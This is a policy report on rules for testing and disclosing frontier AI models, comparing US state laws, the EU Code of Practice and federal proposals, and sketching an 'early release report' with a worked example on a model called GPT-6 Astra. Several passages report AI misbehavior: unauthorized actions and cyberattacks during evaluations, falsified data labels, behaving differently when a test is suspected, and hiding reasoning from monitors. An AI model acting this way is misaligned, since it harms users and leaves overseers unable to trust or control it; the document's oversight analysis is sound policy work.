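SB 315 was the only American AI law that required third-party audits when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reviewed it in July 2026. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety and must get access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

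These are good protections, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, whereas the Pentagon's Director does not depend on a weapon's contractor for future work.

The bigger limitation is that the law does not require the auditor to test the model or give an opinion on whether it is safe. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, reports and internal use, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor must describe any material departure from those requirements, which should include a test that the company promised in its framework but skipped. But a company with an undemanding framework could follow it fully and get a clean audit.

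The audit is also yearly, so it may come many months after a release, when customers have already moved on to a newer model. It would be more useful for correcting a company's habits than for warning a model's first users.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it sends the state the same redacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly allowed officials to request access to the report, but again "with redactions". Congress has a stronger right to the Pentagon test office's reports, which it receives unedited.

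### The European model report

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and let it demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds and keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models.

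Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that do not sign it can show compliance with the Act in other ways. Signatories must give the AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" before they place a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Model Report covers how the developer identified, analyzed and reduced systemic risks.

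The Code's report is mainly for a regulator, the AI Office, whereas California's is for the public. The Code calls for a published summary only "as necessary", in the words of LexBlog's list of its commitments. The AI Office should therefore learn more than Californians do, but European users may learn less.

The Code also lets a developer deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately provides an interim report, which must include its reasons for going ahead. The detailed analysis can thus arrive about three weeks after the public gets the model. The extension covers only the report, because the Code expects the developer to complete its risk assessment before release. An interim report is therefore not an admission that tests are unfinished, though a developer short of time may be tempted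 to use the three weeks to finish testing too.

The Code normally calls for independent outside evaluators as well as the developer's own. It makes exceptions, for example when a new model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer writes the model report even when outside evaluators take part.

Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is much more than $1 million, but the Commission has had this power for only about two months. The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would not treat signatories as having broken the Code if they were acting in good faith but had not yet fully implemented it, according to Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025).

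### Promises that nobody can enforce

The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early versions of their models for evaluation before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit models for government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

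Under these arrangements, outsiders could assess the model itself before the public can use it, which the state laws do not provide for. A developer can still decline the assessment, or release the model regardless of the results.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is unenforceable. It describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not set a common auditor or testing method.

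In the AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders, the signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. A former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks criticized this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, noting that a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement. The criticism is fair, although the accord is a little firmer near the end, where the companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text.

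In practice, outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments, because the four layers have no deadline and the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. A company could follow the whole accord without publishing anything about a new model.

### Late and missing system cards

Before SB 53, some of the largest developers released models weeks before publishing their model cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said it considered the release experimental and had tested the model for safety. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and did not publish a model card until August 20. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the public could not see the results for those six weeks.

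OpenAI never published a separate system card for GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. It explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Neither company's explanation would be enough on its own under SB 53. Calling a model "experimental" does not exempt its developer if customers can put the model to ordinary use. OpenAI's argument could still succeed, but only if training the model took fewer calculations than the law's threshold, because coverage does not depend on whether a newer or more capable model exists. Developers rarely publish the number of training calculations, so outsiders often cannot tell which models the law covers.

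These cases also show that the publication date matters, because users have to decide how far to trust a model while its test results are still private. A late card does not prove that a company skipped its tests. It is unclear whether developers have published their cards more promptly since SB 53 took effect.

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The release had a system card, and OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to OpenAI's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

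OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law. It is unclear whether California's attorney general investigated. The dispute was over how to read the framework, which OpenAI had written and could rewrite as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

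### Unfinished tests and independent authors

The table marks the accord as voluntary because it has no legal force, unlike the state laws and the AI Act behind the European Code.

| Rule | Must the report state which tests are not yet done? | Must the author be independent of the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, release report | No | No, but a large developer must state how far outside evaluators were involved |
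| California SB 53, internal-use summaries | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, model report | Not expressly | No, though the Code normally calls for outside evaluators |
| New York RAISE Act, release report | No, though the state office may be able to add this | No, but a large developer must state how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Illinois SB 315, release report | No | No, but a large developer must state how far outside evaluators were involved |
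| Illinois SB 315, annual audit | Only if skipping a test was a material departure from the law's requirements | Yes |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | Yes for the external assessment, which the company need not publish |

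## Would an early release report suit frontier AI?

Current rules don't require anyone outside an AI company to tell lawmakers which tests a newly released model has not been through. A duty modeled on the Pentagon's early fielding report could fill that gap. No published proposal for exactly this duty has turned up, nor has any comparison between AI testing and the Pentagon's test office. The version below is therefore adapted from the 2006 statute and includes choices that no bill or advocate has endorsed.

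### The proposal

An independent public office would report to the legislature whenever a developer released a frontier model, or began using it widely in-house, before finishing a defined set of tests. The report would describe what the developer and others had tested, what they had not, and the results so far. The developer could still release the model.

| | Early fielding report | Early release report |
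|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Decision to use a major weapon, or to fund its purchase, before the full-rate production decision | Release to outside users, or wide internal use, before the listed tests are complete |
| Tests that count | Initial operational test | A list that the developer files and the office can add to |
| Notice to the office | None required | 30 days |
| Deadline | As soon as practicable | Day of release, or earlier if the developer publishes the model's weights |
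| Readers | Secretary of Defense and four committees of Congress | Committees of the legislature, with a public version on the same day |
| Updates | None required | After 30 days, and whenever a listed test ends |
| Power to stop the release | No | No |

*Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help.

"Wide internal use" would mean use for ordinary work by staff outside the team that builds and tests a model. It belongs in the trigger because a model can do damage before any customer has it. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new internal controls that OpenAI adopted after the "Hugging Face incident", in which its earlier models misbehaved seriously during testing. Models of Astra's class must now pass certain tests and go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI lets its staff use them more widely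 for programming. The end of that period would be a natural trigger for a report.

The notice period corrects a weakness in the 2006 law. With 30 days' notice, the office could collect the evidence before release instead of starting when customers begin using the model.

### Bills that come close

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

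The bill's ban on deployment depends on whether a developer takes part in the program, not on whether its model has finished or passed the tests. On a plain reading, a developer that is taking part could release a model halfway through testing. The Department could argue that a developer is not taking part unless it waits for the results, but the bill does not require it to wait.

The Department would give its report on a model to the developer, so Congress would not hear about that particular release. Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight, including a summary of test outcomes, within 360 days of enactment, and an update at least once a year. The bill's definition of "deploy" also excludes a developer's internal use. A short amendment could fix most of this by having the Department send the committees the report it gives the developer, on the day of release, with a list of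 unfinished tests.

The bill has made little progress. The latest action listed on Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, is its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump dismissed the need for new rules. Hawley has since proposed a separate bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

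The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, takes a different approach. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July and has promoted it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require developers to publish a report on each new model, much as California already does. The very largest developers would also have to hire a private assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce.

The assessor's reports would have some of the qualities an early release report needs. The assessor would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit them first. It would have to describe anything that limited its assessment, and its work would cover internal use. But it would assess the company's safety practices as a whole, and it would have to report only once every six months, so a company could release several models between reports. Congress would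 get an annual summary of safety incidents with the companies' names removed, which would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to rely on a particular model.

A framework discussed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest on timing. The government would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could release the model if the evaluators missed a deadline. The institute points out that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. An early release report would make a missed deadline less harmful, because Congress would at least learn what the evaluators had not finished.

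Other proposals would give the government a veto or something close to it. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for a mandatory independent review that decides whether a model is safe to release. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A report without a veto is a much smaller step, though Trump has suggested he would not sign a bill with any new rules.

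### What would count as early?

AI developers have no equivalent of the Pentagon's initial operational test, so nothing clearly marks the end of testing. They choose their own tests and replace them often.

The Astra card shows why a list of tests written into law would be out of date within a year. OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests because its models did too well on them for the scores to be informative. It also retired two of the three biology tests it had used for its most serious level of risk. In one of those two, some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from the name of a software setting that each question had exactly one right answer.

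Letting the developer alone write the list of tests would reward companies for promising few of them, as California's law does. It would be better for the developer to file a list with the office when it gives notice, and for the office to be able to add to it. This resembles the Director's power to approve operational test plans. Each task on the list should have a defined end, such as a set number of runs or a certain number of days with an outside evaluator. An open-ended task like "study the model's behavior" would make every release count as early, because it is never finished.

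The scope also needs limits. The Senate bill counts it as a loss of control if a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that would include a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. A first version of the list could cover dangerous capabilities, unauthorized actions and the strength of the safeguards. An office could not test how reliably a general-purpose model does every kind of ordinary work, but it could reasonably test the few uses the developer advertises most.

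Finishing a test is also different from passing it. OpenAI set its own thresholds for Astra and called those for its new biology tests preliminary. It drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts to set three of them. That is a sensible way to start when nobody has a better standard, but the report should identify who set the thresholds.

### Who would write it?

The obvious candidate to write such a report in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course Increasing Oversight of AI*. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. That experience is useful, but CAISI depends on the companies'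 consent. It cannot approve their test plans, and it has no duty to tell Congress when a company releases a model before testing is finished.

A classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks determines whether the model falls under President Trump's executive order on government review before release. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, criticized the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Pentagon's arrangement is better in this respect because its Director judges weapons that other officials have specified and bought.

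Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, including in simulated computer networks, and publishes some of its results. It too works by agreement with developers. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's public report on trends is the most robust evidence of AI progress from any government body so far. A report on trends helps with long-term policy, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a newly released model has finished its tests.

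Testing these models also carries risks. In 2026 AISI disclosed that an AI agent had acted without authorization during one of its routine cyber evaluations, and AISI later changed its security arrangements. An office with the right to demand models would need secure facilities and specialist staff from the start. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the Senate bill provides no new money for its program.

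Writing the reports would be more manageable than running all the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology puts the number of leading developers at roughly five. If each released six new models or major updates a year, the office would have to write at most 30 reports a year, and fewer if some developers finished their lists. That is still about eight times the Pentagon office's average for the years with a known count, so the reports would have to be short. The office could rely partly on results from developers and outside evaluators, as the Pentagon's Director relies on tests the services conduct, and do its own testing only on the most important questions.

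An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created a dedicated office, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. But a new office may be unnecessary if Congress gives CAISI a guaranteed right of access and lets its director report without the commerce secretary's approval. If the secretary had to approve the report, an administration that wanted a model on the market could soften it.

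### A private seller with millions of users

The Pentagon buys the weapons its Director criticizes. The Secretary can restrict how troops use a faulty missile, and Congress can refuse to pay for more. Neither has that kind of control over a company selling a model to the public. The government could stop using the model, but most of the company's customers would be outside the government.

This makes the public version of a report much more important for AI than for weapons. A commander who receives a classified warning can order a unit to change its tactics, but nobody can give a model's users such an order. They have to read the warning themselves or hear about it from the businesses through which they use the model. Some large customers would probably respond. For example, a bank could keep a person in charge of a model for another month if it learned that the model's behavior as an unattended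 agent hadn't been fully tested.

The speed of release also rules out a deadline of "as soon as practicable". The Army issued the Manpack radio to one division months before the report on it, but a popular model can reach millions of people in the first week, and they could quickly run into problems that occur only a few times in a long test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own programming work and found that Astra's actions raised a serious flag in 34 of them, or 0.063 percent. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, though customers' tasks will differ from OpenAI's and a flag is not the same as actual harm.

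A report written on the day of release would therefore have to rely on incomplete evidence. The Pentagon's test office has reported on incomplete evidence before, starting with its Land Warrior letter.

Deciding when an update needs a new report is a harder problem. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in the first four weeks. By September 29, it had added sections on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. Weapons software changes too, as the Navy's torpedoes show, but a torpedo does not become a different product within a month. The office would be overwhelmed if every small correction required a new report, but a rule that covered only new model names would miss the agents.

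The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the publication of its weights, that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria. An early release report could reasonably use the same test if the office, not the developer, made the final decision on borderline cases.

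AI suits this kind of report better than weapons do in one respect, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it after release. It can, for example, block certain requests, limit some abilities to approved customers or switch the model off. The faulty torpedo interceptors on the first Navy carrier fitted with them went unrepaired until the ship came home, whereas OpenAI could limit what Astra does for every user without touching anybody's equipment.

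This advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can keep and alter their own copies. For such a model, a report on the day of release could warn users but could not lead to a recall. The proposal therefore requires the report earlier, ideally a few weeks before publication. The developer could still ignore the report, but it would have the findings while it could still delay or cancel publication.

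### Objections

**Trade secrets.** A company's tests and training methods can be valuable, and the Senate bill would let the government demand almost everything, including the weights. An early release report needs much less. In most cases it could name a test, state whether it was finished and summarize the result without revealing how the company built the model. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions, much as California does, but would require developers to send the government the full text. The committees should get the full text too, or a company could hide an embarrassing gap by calling it a secret.

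The First Amendment limits compelled speech, and a company could argue that a law may not force it to criticize its own product. This objection would be weaker here than against rules that make developers write the reports, because the public office would write and sign the report, and the opinions in it would be the government's. The developer would have to supply facts, such as which tests it had run, and American courts usually give the government more room to require plain facts about a product than to require opinions. Requiring the company to explain at length why it thinks its model is safe would be legally riskier.

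A developer would have to give the office 30 days' notice of a release, but would not have to wait for the office's report unless it was publishing the model's weights. The notice period could still be a real disadvantage in a market where competitors release models every few weeks. Urgent security fixes should be exempt. A developer usually knows a month ahead that it intends to release a major model, and it can give notice while it finishes its own tests. For releases of weights, the office should have a fixed deadline for its report so that it could not block a release by being slow.

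A duty to report could also grow into something heavier. Chemical Facility Security News predicted that the Senate bill's demands for information, backed by fines, would turn into active regulation. That may be right about a program with power over deployment. Congress has left the Pentagon's reporting duty almost unchanged for 20 years, which is some evidence that a duty only to report would not grow in this way. But the Pentagon already had a separate rule holding back full production, so Congress had less reason to strengthen the report.

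Criminals could use a public list of unfinished tests to find where a model's safeguards might be weak. This is a serious concern for some tests. If nobody has checked whether a filter works in a certain language, for example, the public version should not name the language. OpenAI already handles its safeguards this way. It published a summary for Astra and kept an internal report with details that attackers might find useful. An early release report could likewise put such details in a restricted annex. The public version should still disclose that a gap exists, because attackers can start probing a released model within minutes, while most customers can't check it themselves.

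The hardest objection to answer is that the report would come too late to matter. No early fielding report is publicly known to have stopped a deployment. Congress is slow, and a report that arrived on the first day of a six-week recess would get little attention. Publishing on the day of release solves part of the problem, since customers and government agencies can act faster than Congress, as can the developer if it wants to. But a company that has already announced a product, with competitors close behind, may prefer to dispute the report. Anyone who thinks a dangerous model could do irreversible harm in its first weeks should prefer a rule that can stop the release, such as the one Third Way proposes.

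### GPT-6 Astra on its first day

On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own risk scale, the first model to do so. The rollout began on September 3, and OpenAI published the system card and a shorter *Safety overview* (2026) the same day.

On September 28, AISI published its finding that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorized cyberattacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Customers could probably have seen AISI's results 25 days earlier in the system card, since its change log does not list them as a later addition. But the card's account of the test does not compare Astra with earlier models.

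OpenAI's own launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a different impression. It described a test in which the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. The safety overview presents Astra as better aligned, meaning more likely to do what its developer and users intend, and does not mention AISI's results. These claims are consistent with AISI's results, because a model can improve on one test and do worse on another. But someone who read only the overview would not know that a government tester had found a problem.

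An early release report could have presented the evidence side by side. The draft below is invented, but its facts come from the system card, parts of which OpenAI has since revised.

| Question | Evidence by September 3 | Still missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can it help with serious cyberattacks? | Yes, according to OpenAI. Irregular, a private testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. | Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reported some against a hardened browser and operating system. They may define "hardened" differently. |
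| Does it stay within its instructions? | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests: 34 serious flags against 73 in 54,218 replayed tasks. AISI saw serious violations in simulations. | AISI was still studying whether Astra acted differently because it suspected a simulation. |
| Does it deceive or sabotage? | Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. | Apollo had three days. It did not consider the low rates substantial evidence, partly because Astra often recognized that it was in a test. |
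| Would monitoring catch it? | Less reliably than before. Astra can control its written reasoning better, which helps it hide what it is doing when told to. | AISI did not complete its tests of how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent. |
| Can it help make biological weapons? | OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards as a precaution. None of four newer tests reached the "Critical" level. | OpenAI set the thresholds itself. Further laboratory studies could change the "High" rating. |

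The first paragraph of the report might have read like this: *OpenAI has released Astra before outside evaluators finished testing it. The evidence is good enough to conclude that the model is unusually capable at cyberattacks. It is not good enough to judge whether the model stays within its instructions when it works unattended on security tasks, or whether monitoring would catch it if it did not.*

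The office could then have recommended that customers keep a person in charge of such tasks until AISI finished its follow-up work, and that OpenAI give AISI time to complete the missing tests. These modest recommendations would not have burdened most users, since most people do not use a model to test the security of computer networks.

The report would have revealed almost no new facts, because OpenAI had already disclosed the unfinished tests. OpenAI deserves particular credit for disclosing the decline in monitoring (the fourth row), which it put among the main points of its safety overview. An independent author could have added a judgment about which gaps mattered, in a page or two that a committee's staff would read. The system card is far longer, and the limits on AISI's and Apollo's work appear deep inside it.

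The case also reflects well on OpenAI, which included the unfinished tests in its card. Another company could have left them out, and the state laws would probably have allowed it. The office's right to the test list would matter most with such a developer, because outsiders would otherwise have no way to know what was missing.

An update would have been due on October 3, 30 days after the release. By then the office could have included AISI's comparison with earlier models and OpenAI's corrections to the card, such as new scores on a health test the company had initially set up wrongly. The office could also have stated which of Astra's tests OpenAI had repeated for the always-on agents.
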